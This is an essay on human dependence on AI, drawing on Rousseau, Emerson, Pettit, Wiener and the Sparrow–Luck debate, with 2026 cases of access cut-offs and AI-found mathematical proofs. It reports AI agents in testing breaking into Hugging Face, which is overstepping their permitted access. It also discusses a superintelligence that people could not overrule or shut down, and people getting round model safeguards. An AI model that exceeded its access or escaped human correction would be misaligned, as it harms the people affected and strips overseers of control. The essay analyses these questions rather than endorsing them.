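Andy Masley's *The lump of cognition fallacy* defends the everyday use of chatbots by arguing that people who fear them wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of thinking to do. Economists call the same mistake about work the lump of labour fallacy, and people who fear that immigrants will take their jobs often make it. (Masley credits the name "lump of cognition" to Louis Anslow, who runs the Pessimists Archive.) People already leave some thinking to others. Someone who watches a film lets other people invent the story, the music and the sets, and may then think about it for days. Supermarkets have similar layouts so that shoppers don't have to think about where to find the milk. Masley has chatbots search for sources, as a human research assistant would, and then reads and checks the sources himself.

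He doesn't think people should hand over everything. He lists five cases in which it is bad to outsource thinking:

- It builds tacit knowledge that one will need later, as homework does.
- It expresses care for someone else, as when a friend asks for help.
- It is a valuable experience in itself.
- It would be deceptive to fake, like messages on a dating app.
- It concerns something terribly important, and one doesn't fully trust whoever would do it.

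All five also apply to human helpers, which fits the continuity view well. A student who pays a classmate to do her homework learns as little as one who has a chatbot do it.

*Outsourcing thinking*, a reply from January 2026, accepts the list but argues that three of its items cover much more of life than Masley supposes. Its author thinks people expect any personal text, on a dating app or elsewhere, to be in the writer's own words, but don't expect this of code or recipes. Planning a holiday can be a valuable experience, yet AI companies advertise it as a chore for their chatbots. Dull work also builds tacit knowledge. As a piano student, the author kept playing much the same riffs when improvising jazz, and a tutor explained that good improvisers first memorize many existing tunes. Similarly, a researcher who lets a chatbot do all her project administration may no longer know the project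 well enough to make bigger decisions.

The author agrees that there isn't a fixed amount of thinking to do, but argues that it's also a fallacy to assume it doesn't matter what people think about as long as they think about something. A chatbot could send a friend birthday wishes every year, but someone who remembers the date herself has also thought about her friend. This is a fair objection to relying too heavily on the extended mind thesis, because even if Otto's notebook contains his beliefs, people value memory for more than storing correct information such as addresses.

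Part of this disagreement is about taste, since someone who hates planning holidays may lose nothing by leaving it to AI. Losing tacit knowledge isn't a matter of taste, because people often don't realise what a dull task was teaching them until they stop doing it. If the reply is right about how much of life the list covers, AI could do a lot of harm even if it isn't a new kind of thing. Few people could ever afford a ghostwriter and a personal assistant, but a chatbot can do much of the work of both for almost nothing.

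### The argument from breadth

The main objection to the continuity view is that earlier thinking tools did one narrow job by fixed rules, while AI can choose the problem, write the argument and then check it. A driver who follows her GPS at every turn has usually still decided where to go and can see whether she has arrived.

Kelly and Burkell (2025), in *A new kind of cognitive tool*, make this argument about education. They borrow the philosopher Richard Heersmink's distinction between tools that do a small, routine part of a larger task, such as calculators, and tools that do most or all of a demanding task, such as navigation systems. AI can be either kind of tool. It can proofread a student's essay, or it can write the essay and leave her to type the prompt and look for mistakes.

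So far AI resembles the older tools, but Kelly and Burkell think it differs in the abilities that people stop practising. They use Benjamin Bloom's 1956 ranking of educational goals, which puts recalling facts near the bottom and analysing, combining and evaluating ideas at the top. In the mid-1970s, 72% of respondents to a survey by the magazine *Mathematics Teacher* opposed giving calculators to seventh-graders. Schools eventually accepted calculators, probably because students lost some practice in basic arithmetic but got more time for harder problems. AI can do the harder problems too. Kelly and Burkell worry even about students who only ask it for ideas or explanations, which many universities allow, because coming up with ideas may be what a course is meant to teach.

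Someone who thinks AI continues the old pattern can answer that it should be compared with other people rather than with gadgets, because people have always been able to take over whole tasks. A government minister has civil servants who decide which problems reach her desk, draft her policies and check the figures. She may rely on them too much, but it would be odd to call this a new kind of dependence. However, the civil servants get the practice that the minister misses, and AI could take over their jobs too.

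Masley's point that thinking leads to more thinking helps less here than it seems to. Students still had harder mathematics to do because calculators couldn't do it. There will always be more to think about, but if AI can do the new work as well as the old, people may not be the ones doing the thinking. The economic argument has the same problem, because an economy can create plenty of new work without creating jobs for people if machines can do that work too.

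People might keep thinking even when they don't need to, for pleasure or to understand something themselves. Computers have long been better than people at chess, and people still play it. Few people, though, do fractions for pleasure. If some abilities develop only through work that people would rather avoid, AI's breadth matters a great deal, because it gives them many more chances to avoid that work.

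People still partly decide how much they hand over to AI. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* points out that an AI's answer may prompt a student to reframe her problem or reconsider an assumption. Kelly and Burkell would like teachers to use AI this way, as a partner that questions and challenges students. They also advise schools to delay its use for complex tasks until the later years. Although they reject the comparison with calculators, their advice is close to what schools already do with them, since students usually get calculators only after learning basic arithmetic. This approach will be harder to apply to AI, because a teacher can tell when a child has mastered long division, whereas learning to judge an argument has no end point.

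## The case that what matters is whose will one depends on

A minister who lets civil servants decide which problems reach her desk may lose practice. The civil servants may also steer her towards something they want and she doesn't, which a stove can't do. On the third view of dependence, the risk of being steered matters more than how new a technology is or how much of life it takes over.

The view goes back to the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. In Book Two of *Emile* (1762), his treatise on education, he distinguished dependence on things, which comes from nature and "does no harm to freedom and engenders no vices," from dependence on people, which comes from society and corrupts both master and slave. He thought that people put up with necessity but not with another person's ill will. For example, a child who is told "There is none left" accepts it unless he thinks it is a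 lie.

Rousseau's main example of a dependent person is a king. The king gives the orders, but he sees his country through his ministers' eyes, so he ends up wanting what they lead him to want. The ministers depend on their clerks and mistresses in the same way. Rousseau concluded that only someone who can act without another person's help follows his own will. Since people in society do need each other, he proposed putting law in place of men. If laws were as inflexible as the laws of nature, and no individual could override them, depending on people would again be like depending on things.

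In Rousseau's view, things never harm freedom, because freedom reaches only as far as a person's own strength. Snow that traps a family without fuel therefore takes away none of their freedom, even though they can't go anywhere. Someone who thinks people are freer the more they can do will disagree, and will count losing any useful tool as losing some freedom. They might still accept that being stuck at home because a neighbour has locked the gate is worse than being stuck there because of snow.

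Rousseau used "things" to mean hunger, hard ground and the like. Few modern tools are things in that sense, because somebody supplies them. Depending on AI could mean depending on the will of its owners, or on the will of the AI itself, if it has aims.

### The owner's will

Electricity, like Rousseau's extra arms, does work for people. An AI assistant does too when it writes software, but when it summarises the news or compares two schools for a parent, it also describes the world to them. The company that runs it could slant those descriptions slightly for millions of people, who would notice only if they checked another source. An electricity company has no such power over its customers. The 2026 disputes described below, however, were about access to AI, and whether people have access is much easier to observe than a slant.

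Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, offered a way to compare how much power different suppliers have. Richard Emerson, an American sociologist, argued that power belongs to a relation, so it is empty to call someone powerful without saying over whom. On his account, A's dependence on B rises with A's stake in what B supplies. It falls as A's alternatives improve, counting whatever it costs to use them. B's power over A equals that dependence:

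power of B over A = dependence of A on B

Emerson defined B's power over A as the amount of A's resistance that B could overcome, whether or not B ever tries. He left it to experiments to find out exactly how A's stake in what B controls and A's alternatives to B combine to make A dependent.

Suppose an AI assistant is worth $500 a month to a bookkeeper, and her best alternative would be worth $350 a month after its costs. She will then pay up to $150 a month for the assistant before switching. If a free model that she can run herself improves until it is worth $450 a month after costs, the most she will pay drops to $50. The assistant's owner then has less power over her, even if she uses it as much as before.

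Her own skill is one of her alternatives to the assistant. If doing the books by hand was the option worth $350, and years of relying on the assistant have reduced that to $250, the company can now charge her up to $250. Deskilling can therefore increase a provider's power over its users, besides any harm it does to their work. But if a rival assistant is just as good and cheap, losing the skill doesn't weaken her position.

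Dependence runs in both directions, since a provider needs customers. But a company with more than a billion users won't miss one bookkeeper. Emerson listed four ways for the weaker side to reduce such an imbalance:

- She can care less about what the supplier offers.
- She can find other sources. In a town with only one lender, for example, home builders are ready to welcome another.
- She can make the supplier care more about keeping her, often by giving it status.
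- She can join with others so that the supplier has to deal with them as a group, as workers do in a union.

A single user can try to use AI less or switch to another provider. She has little hope of making OpenAI value her as a customer, and organising its other users would take a lot of work.

### Access withdrawn

In late August 2026 OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool that Elon Musk's company SpaceX had recently bought. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service (quoted in Slashdot, *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor*, 2026). Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor*, treats the decision as an escalation of the long conflict between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

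Whichever explanation is better, the programmers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor had no part in the dispute. They depended on Cursor, which depended on OpenAI, much as Rousseau's king depended on clerks he had never met. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, OpenAI planned the cut-off for 12 November. That gave the programmers about eleven weeks to find another tool or model.

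Users of Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, lost access within hours of a US government order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

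The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute to see when it would stop answering. At 9:59 that evening he got an error message saying that the model was "not available" and that he should use an older one. The message resembles "There is none left", but Rousseau's child would have had reason to object to it, because the model still existed and officials had ordered Anthropic to withhold it. The message did link to the company's explanation.

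The government feared that people could get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence of only one narrow technique, which exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the letter gave no details of the security concern, so users had little evidence for deciding who was right. The government first let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

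By Emerson's measure, few people can have depended heavily on Fable 5, since Anthropic's other models and those of its rivals still worked. People depended more on the US government, which also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). A designer in Nairobi who keeps accounts with two American companies is well protected if one of them raises its prices or goes bankrupt, but poorly protected against an order that covers both, and she can't vote against the officials who give it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need to check the nationality of people who use their AI.

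A supplier can also change its terms without cutting anyone off. Anthropic required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. It admitted that the change hurt its relations with customers. Customers who disliked the requirement had to accept it if they wanted Fable, and by power Emerson meant the ability to overcome that sort of resistance. A supplier uses the same power when it raises its prices and customers pay despite resenting the increase.

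Models that people can download are the most independent alternative, since they are mostly outside a provider's control. By November 2026 Willison was running one, Qwen 3.8 27B, on his laptop. A model small enough for a laptop can't do everything that the largest ones can, but the option of switching to it limits how much a provider can demand, even of people who never install it.

A downloaded model's answers still reflect how its maker trained it, so a user who relies on it for news or advice may still be seeing things from the maker's point of view. But her copy stays the same until she replaces it, and other people can test an identical copy for slant. Such testing is much harder when a company can alter the model at any time.

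### Law in place of men

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has developed the modern republican account of what is wrong with depending on someone's will. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes the three conditions for domination from Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997). One party dominates another to the extent that:

1. it is able to interfere,
2. it can do so on an arbitrary basis,
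3. and the interference affects choices that the other party could otherwise make.

Interference is arbitrary if the interferer alone decides whether to interfere, and nothing forces them to consider the affected people's interests as those people see them. A kind slave-owner who never gives an order still dominates his slaves, because he could start giving orders tomorrow. A tax interferes with everyone who pays it, but it need not dominate them if they can effectively contest it.

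These conditions explain why few people feel dominated by their electricity supplier. A household has an enormous stake in electricity and usually only one set of wires to get it from, so by Emerson's measure it is more dependent on the grid than most people are on AI. An unregulated owner of those wires could demand almost anything, but in most rich countries public regulators limit what the owner can charge. Suppliers usually have to give notice before they disconnect a household, and they can't disconnect one over a personal quarrel. A customer who thinks a supplier has broken the rules can complain to someone who can overrule it.

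Emerson used the word "authority" for power that a group both supports and limits. A dean can make a professor hand in his grades on time because the rest of the faculty agree that he should, but they would take the professor's side if the dean told him to polish the dean's car. Similarly, the law lets an electricity supplier cut off some people for not paying their bills, but not for criticising it. This is a rough version of Rousseau's remedy, because regulators can be too friendly to the companies they oversee and people can rewrite the rules, whereas Rousseau wanted laws that no human force could overcome.

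Anthropic asked for something similar in June 2026, when it sought protection from the government's discretion. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe AI, but said this should happen through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Users could ask for the same protection from the discretion of AI companies. OpenAI, for example, doubted that Cursor's new owner would respect its terms of service. It had written those terms itself, and it also decided what to do about its doubts.

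Rules for electricity would not transfer easily to AI, however. An electricity supplier doesn't need to know what its customers do with the current, but an AI company may have to refuse people who would use a model to attack computer systems. A duty to serve everyone would prevent such refusals. The law could still require the company to give its reasons, warn customers in ordinary cases before cutting them off, and let them appeal to someone else.

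A slant in an assistant's advice seems harder to regulate than voltage, which can be measured and has an agreed standard. People disagree about what an assistant should say about an election or a religious school, and a government that enforced its own answer would be replacing the company's will with its own. Law is therefore better at limiting the power to withhold AI than the power to shape what its users see. Having several assistants whose makers don't share an owner or a government would probably do more to limit the second power.

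A company might also argue that it doesn't dominate anyone by withdrawing a service, just as a baker who closes his shop doesn't interfere with his customers. In the earlier example of the translator, this defence covers only part of her loss. Her score drops by 30 points when the company withdraws its AI. Of those, 20 are help that has stopped, as with the baker, but the other 10 are ability she would have had if the company had never existed. She chose to rely on the AI, so this may not be the company's fault, especially if it warned her. But the company has more to answer for than the baker does, and the comparison gets weaker as users lose more skill.

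### A machine with its own aims

The arguments so far have treated AI as something other people control. WNYC's *Is The Concern Artificial Intelligence — Or Autonomy?*, a 2017 commentary, argues that even the smartest computers are only tools. It says "their intentions are our intentions", whereas the simplest organism has interests of its own, such as food. The commentary takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that the real danger is people depending too much on machines, not machines ruling people.

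The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, had been less sure. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. He supposed that many Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must have steered their masters more than they obeyed them. Hegel's master is in trouble because he needs the slave's work, but Wiener's Roman is in trouble because the slave understands more than he does, which makes him more like Rousseau's king.

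Comparing an AI to a captured philosopher assumes part of what the comparison is meant to show, that the AI has wishes of its own. The philosopher had his before he was captured, but a machine gets its aims from how people build and train it, and becoming more intelligent need not give it new ones.

Wiener also argued that even an obedient machine could do harm. Programs that learned checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He expected such machines to find strategies that their makers didn't understand, and to act faster than people could react. People might not discover what a machine was doing until it was too late to stop it, so he thought they had to be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. Wiener imagined a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. Its owner could go bankrupt with bottles he couldn't sell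 before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Rousseau's division doesn't fit the bottle factory well. The factory seems like a flood because nobody wants to ruin the owner. But unlike a flood, a learning machine may change what it does to reach a target. If people get in its way, it could behave much as a determined person would, whether or not it wants anything the way people do.

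In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Willison called it an accidental cyberattack and "science fiction that happened". OpenAI had meant to test the agents' abilities, not to attack another company, so it is hard to argue that the agents' intentions were simply OpenAI's.

### A friendly master

Robert Sparrow's argument is about a far more powerful machine, a superintelligence that greatly exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence hope to make it friendly, so that it would look after human interests. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once said that, if people were lucky, such machines might keep them as pets. Sparrow objects that the pets of kind owners are still pets. His argument, as Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs it, is roughly this:

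1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices dominates us, even if it never does interfere.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
5. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that a friendly machine would be a dictator even if it interfered only for our own good. Nor would he be satisfied if the machine asked people what they wanted and listened. He thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", which means that rulers must justify what they do and must lose their power if people reject the justification. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but a superintelligence could outwit anyone who tried to overthrow it.

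Even if engineers could guarantee that the machine would never want to harm anyone, Sparrow thinks people would not be free if it could still harm them whenever it wanted, because they would survive only as long as it chose to let them. He thinks they would be free if its design made it unable to act against them, but he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. He also fears that a machine with a fixed idea of human interests might be wrong about them.

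He adds Pettit's "eyeball test", under which free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People living under a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to flatter it, as dogs work to please whoever feeds them.

Sparrow suspects that writers on friendly AI overlook this partly because some of their funders already have vast power over the people who use their products. That may explain what people choose to write about, but it doesn't affect whether a friendly superintelligence would be a master. It also connects Sparrow's worry about machines with the older worry about their owners, since a company can be benevolent and uncontrolled too.

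Morgan Luck replies by applying Sparrow's argument about superintelligence to God. He assumes only that God is all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, and leaves open whether God ever intervenes. But God could intervene, and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. If a machine's kindness doesn't stop it from dominating people, God's goodness doesn't either. So anyone who accepts the argument should also hope that God doesn't exist. Luck expects many people to find this hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but would like to.

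They need to reject one of the steps, and Luck suggests the first. He imagines a future in which people corrupted by luxury decide to protect their way of life by attacking every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one version, their superintelligence can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the other, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the machine dominates people in it. He concludes that we should want optimal freedom, meaning as much freedom as we can have while something could still stop us for the right reasons.

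Luck finds support in family life. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents can't raise children well without some uncontrolled power over them, and that children are better off when parents have it. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children.

Sparrow can answer both of Luck's arguments. A convinced republican can accept that such a God would leave people unfree and still hold the theory. Someone can also consistently hope that God exists and refuse to build a superintelligence, because God is good by definition, whereas engineers might wrongly believe they had made a good machine.

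The story about the aliens is more difficult for Sparrow. Republicans allow a state to stop crimes as long as the public controls the state. But in Luck's story the public itself wants to commit the crime, so only something the public doesn't control can prevent it. This does suggest that other things can matter more than freedom from domination. But it doesn't show how people could tell in advance whether a machine would use its power only for the right reasons. Parents have neighbours and courts to watch them, and their children grow up. Nobody could supervise a superintelligence in that way, and Luck himself isn't confident that a friendly one would be the right kind of master.

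### The off switch

Sparrow's argument and Luck's reply apply only to a machine that people can't overrule, and people can overrule present systems. On 12 June 2026, a government letter was enough to take Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, out of use within five hours. Wiener's warning about speed and mistaken purposes does apply to present AI agents, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Emerson's account and Pettit's conditions also apply today, but to the companies and officials who control AI.

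A machine might not need to be superintelligent to become hard to overrule. Officials could switch off Fable 5 with fairly little disruption because people had other models to use. If hospitals and banks could no longer work without one system, officials might hesitate to switch it off even when it did something they disliked. By Emerson's reasoning, this would give the system's owner great power. It would also give the system some power if it had its own aims and could refuse to work.

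Protecting people from a model's owner and protecting them from the model itself also call for opposite remedies. Downloadable models protect people from the owner's will because nobody can take the copies back, but this also means nobody could recall them if the model turned out to have dangerous aims. A model kept on a company's own computers can be shut down, but whoever controls the shutdown has power over everyone who relies on the model. Rousseau's remedy would be to keep the ability to shut it down and put that power under law, so that officials and companies could use it only for stated reasons that the people affected could challenge.

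## Whether people can reproduce, check or understand what AI does

Green's claim that AI is different rests largely on his fear that nobody will know how to do what it does. But knowing how to do something can mean being able to produce a result, check it or understand it, and people often have one of these abilities without the others.

Suppose a computer factors 8,051 into 83 × 97. Finding those factors by hand could take a while, but anyone who can multiply can check them in a minute. Understanding the result takes more than checking it. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7² knows that it must equal (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), and can use the same trick to factor 3,599.

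People who can't produce a result themselves have to go without it when the AI is unavailable. If they can't check the result, they won't notice when the AI is wrong or its owner has tampered with it. If they don't understand the result, they may still be able to use it but will struggle to adapt it to a new problem.

No one could build a power grid alone, but engineers have written down how to build one, and together they can design, inspect and repair every part. Science also depends on knowledge that only a group has, as Hardwig's physicists showed. So whether people can follow an AI's reasoning together is a fairer test than whether one person can. Mathematics is a good place to try this test because its results can be very hard to find but very reliable once checked. That also makes it the easiest case, so success in mathematics may not carry over to medicine or politics.

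### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians faced this problem long before modern AI. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to a long list of cases and having a computer work through them. The logician Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that anyone could rerun the program, but nobody could realistically read the whole proof.

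Ludwig Wittgenstein held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that people can recognise and reproduce it. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the new proof was not surveyable, and that mathematicians who accepted it had changed their idea of what a proof is. They believed the theorem partly because a machine had run without finding a problem, which is more like relying on an experiment than following an argument.

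This may exaggerate the change. Mathematicians already relied on long proofs that they hadn't read, and a person checking the cases by hand would probably have made more mistakes than the computer did. Appel and Haken also had the idea for the proof and understood why their list covered every possible map. The computer did only the part that was too tedious for people. In 2026 AI began to supply the ideas as well.

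### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that the prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution. As Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he released the proof only as source code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The code was about 17 million lines long, so someone who read a line every second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish.

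But nobody has to read a Lean proof to know that it is correct. A person has to read the statement of the theorem, to be sure that it says what it should, and then trust Lean's axioms and its kernel, the part of the program that accepts or rejects each step. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, did this within a day. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four checks:

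- All 175,187 files compiled.
- The theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- Lean's kernel accepted every file when he ran the proof through it again.
- A second kernel, which other people had written independently, found no errors in the 1,484,729 items that the theorems depend on.

The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) adds in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the checks ruled out cheating by quietly changing a definition or exploiting a loophole in the software.

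The kernels, not Claude, determined whether the proof passed Rubinstein's checks, and others repeated the work separately. The checks were therefore not circular, even though Rubinstein used Claude to run them and Claude had also helped to find the proof. A kernel does one narrow job that its programmers understand, so relying on it is tool dependence, like relying on a calculator. Relying on Claude to find the proof was intelligence dependence, which was safe partly because people could rely on the kernels to check it.

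By this standard, people can check the AI's proof better than they can check many human ones. On the same day, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo presented a rival proof, 940 pages long and written without AI. According to *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), about ninety people used AI coding agents to help translate it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the argument rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

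People have been slower to understand the proof. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Rubinstein wrote a guide for human readers with the help of three AI assistants. The version of 22 November is 265 pages long and derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. It reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements but proves none of them outright. These gaps are in the guide's explanation, since Lean had checked the proof itself in full.

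On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Reading it at a line a second would take about 21 hours. They also released a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, so the shortest proof isn't necessarily the easiest to follow. An interactive map of the argument and a 73-page account listing the steps still taken on trust also appeared within ten days of the announcement. The company Axiom extended the method to related problems, but its results assume three theorems from the literature.

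AI wrote much of this material, so people were depending on it to explain its own proof. This needn't worry readers who can use the explanation to master the argument, just as a student who learns calculus from a teacher can afterwards do it without him. They have mastered it if they can explain the proof to a colleague without the AI's help. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Their interest suggests that people will come to understand the proof, though it is little evidence of how much they understood by then.

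### Proofs that people simplified

The Riemann proof is an extreme case, and people caught up with some of AI's other results much faster. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which gives faster methods for two basic problems in computer science: finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Experts had conjectured that no method could do noticeably better than the known ones, and many other results relied on that conjecture. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. Strengthening a proof is hard without understanding it, so their work is better evidence that people understand the proof than a mathematician's saying that she follows it.

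Later that month an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve the hardest examples of a certain kind of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

In December Anthropic posted a paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. The answer is no. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), the paper gives a counterexample and is only five pages long, so an expert can read it line by line. A counterexample is a bit like the factors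 of 8,051, because people may be able to confirm that it works without seeing how anyone could have thought of it.

These cases suggest that AI's reasoning is not inherently beyond people. Nobody had solved these problems without AI, but experts could work with the solutions once they existed. AI also solves problems that people have already solved. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes a test in which mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they knew but had never posted online. For seven of them, at least one of four AI systems produced a solution that expert referees considered flawless or in need of only minor revisions. In those cases, people could produce, check and understand what the AI did.

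However, these are famous problems or carefully refereed tests. Tao also describes a website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It has received dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for. Some submitters say they aren't qualified to judge the proofs themselves. Dozens of people worked on the Riemann proof because the problem is famous. A correct but dull result about graphs may never attract a reader, and the number of such results is growing much faster than the number of mathematicians.

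People may fail to understand much of what AI does even if they could understand any particular piece of it. For example, an AI's proof can be stored on a server without anyone needing to read it. Engineers, by contrast, have to understand a power grid's substations to build and maintain them.

### What a correct proof can lack

It isn't obvious why this matters if the proofs are right. Yates points out that hundreds of earlier theorems assumed the Riemann hypothesis. All of them now hold, and mathematicians can use them without knowing why the hypothesis is true.

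In a 1999 thought experiment that Enayat retells, the philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a computer called Pythiagora that could determine whether any mathematical statement was true. Mathematicians with such a machine would no longer need proofs to establish truth, but Rav thought they would lose a great deal if they stopped proving things, because a proof also contains methods and connections they can use elsewhere. This is why they look for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true. AI supplies proofs, so it gives people more than Pythiagora would, but the practical difference is small if nobody reads them.

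De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a traditional proof lets a mathematician believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because in principle she can work through the proof alone. They therefore think a proof should be intelligible and people should be able to share it. By their standard, someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because the proof checker Lean verified it is relying on testimony, though the testimony is unusually reliable.

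The article is right that a formal check doesn't replace an explanation, though "empty" seems too harsh for a result that confirmed so much other work and that people were already beginning to understand. Tao similarly would not publish a result unless its authors could give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete even if a computer has verified it. After people have explained a result, others still have to absorb it into their own work and eventually into textbooks. He considers this last stage the most valuable and the one AI is least able to speed up.

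Tao also warns that an explanation can be too smooth. When mathematicians write up a proof, they tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or an unusually careful step, which show readers where to slow down. AI often writes at length about the trivial parts and says little about the interesting ones. As a young man, he wrote frustrated notes on the papers of Jean Bourgain, a famously difficult writer, and learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through them.

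Mathematicians can protect their understanding by changing how they work. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes how Fields Medal winner Martin Hairer tries to find faults in an argument, traces its sources and rewrites it in his own words. This takes time, and colleagues who skip it will publish more. Enayat worries about AI increasingly building on its own mathematics before people have digested it. To understand the newest result, a mathematician would then first have to understand a long series of others that nobody had explained, which would be possible in principle but might take a whole career.

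### Teaching people what a machine has learned

Chess is a harder test than mathematical proof of whether people can learn the knowledge in an AI system. A chess program outputs only a move, without the written argument that a proof-writing AI at least provides, and its knowledge of chess is spread over millions of numbers in its network.

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers still found many human ideas about chess inside it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that humans didn't have.

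They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines that it had considered. Let z⁺ be the activity in part of its network at a given move of the chosen line, and z⁻ the activity at the same move of a worse line. Each is a long list of numbers. They then searched for a list of weights, v, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every move they compared. The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Many lists of weights would satisfy this, so they chose the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which makes most of them zero. Such a v represents a "concept", something that the good line has more of than the bad ones. (For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.)

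To find which of these concepts could be taught, the researchers kept only those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. This removed 97.6% of them. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the rest because those fitted human games about as well as AlphaZero's own, leaving fewer than two in a hundred of the original concepts.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each attempted chess puzzles based on three or four of them, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. They did better on eight of the thirteen concepts,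 the same on three and worse on two.

In one chess puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a black pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. The extra bishop move looks like a waste of time, but a strong player can see why it works once someone points this out.

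The experiment had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from luck with the puzzles. Schut and colleagues also concede that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general, and they call their result a proof of concept. They had selected the concepts for being teachable, at least to a machine. In an earlier version of the paper (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), they called AlphaZero's knowledge "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The evidence supports this for some of the knowledge but has little bearing on the concepts they filtered out. Even for the concepts they taught, they weren't sure they could describe in words what the puzzles had in common.

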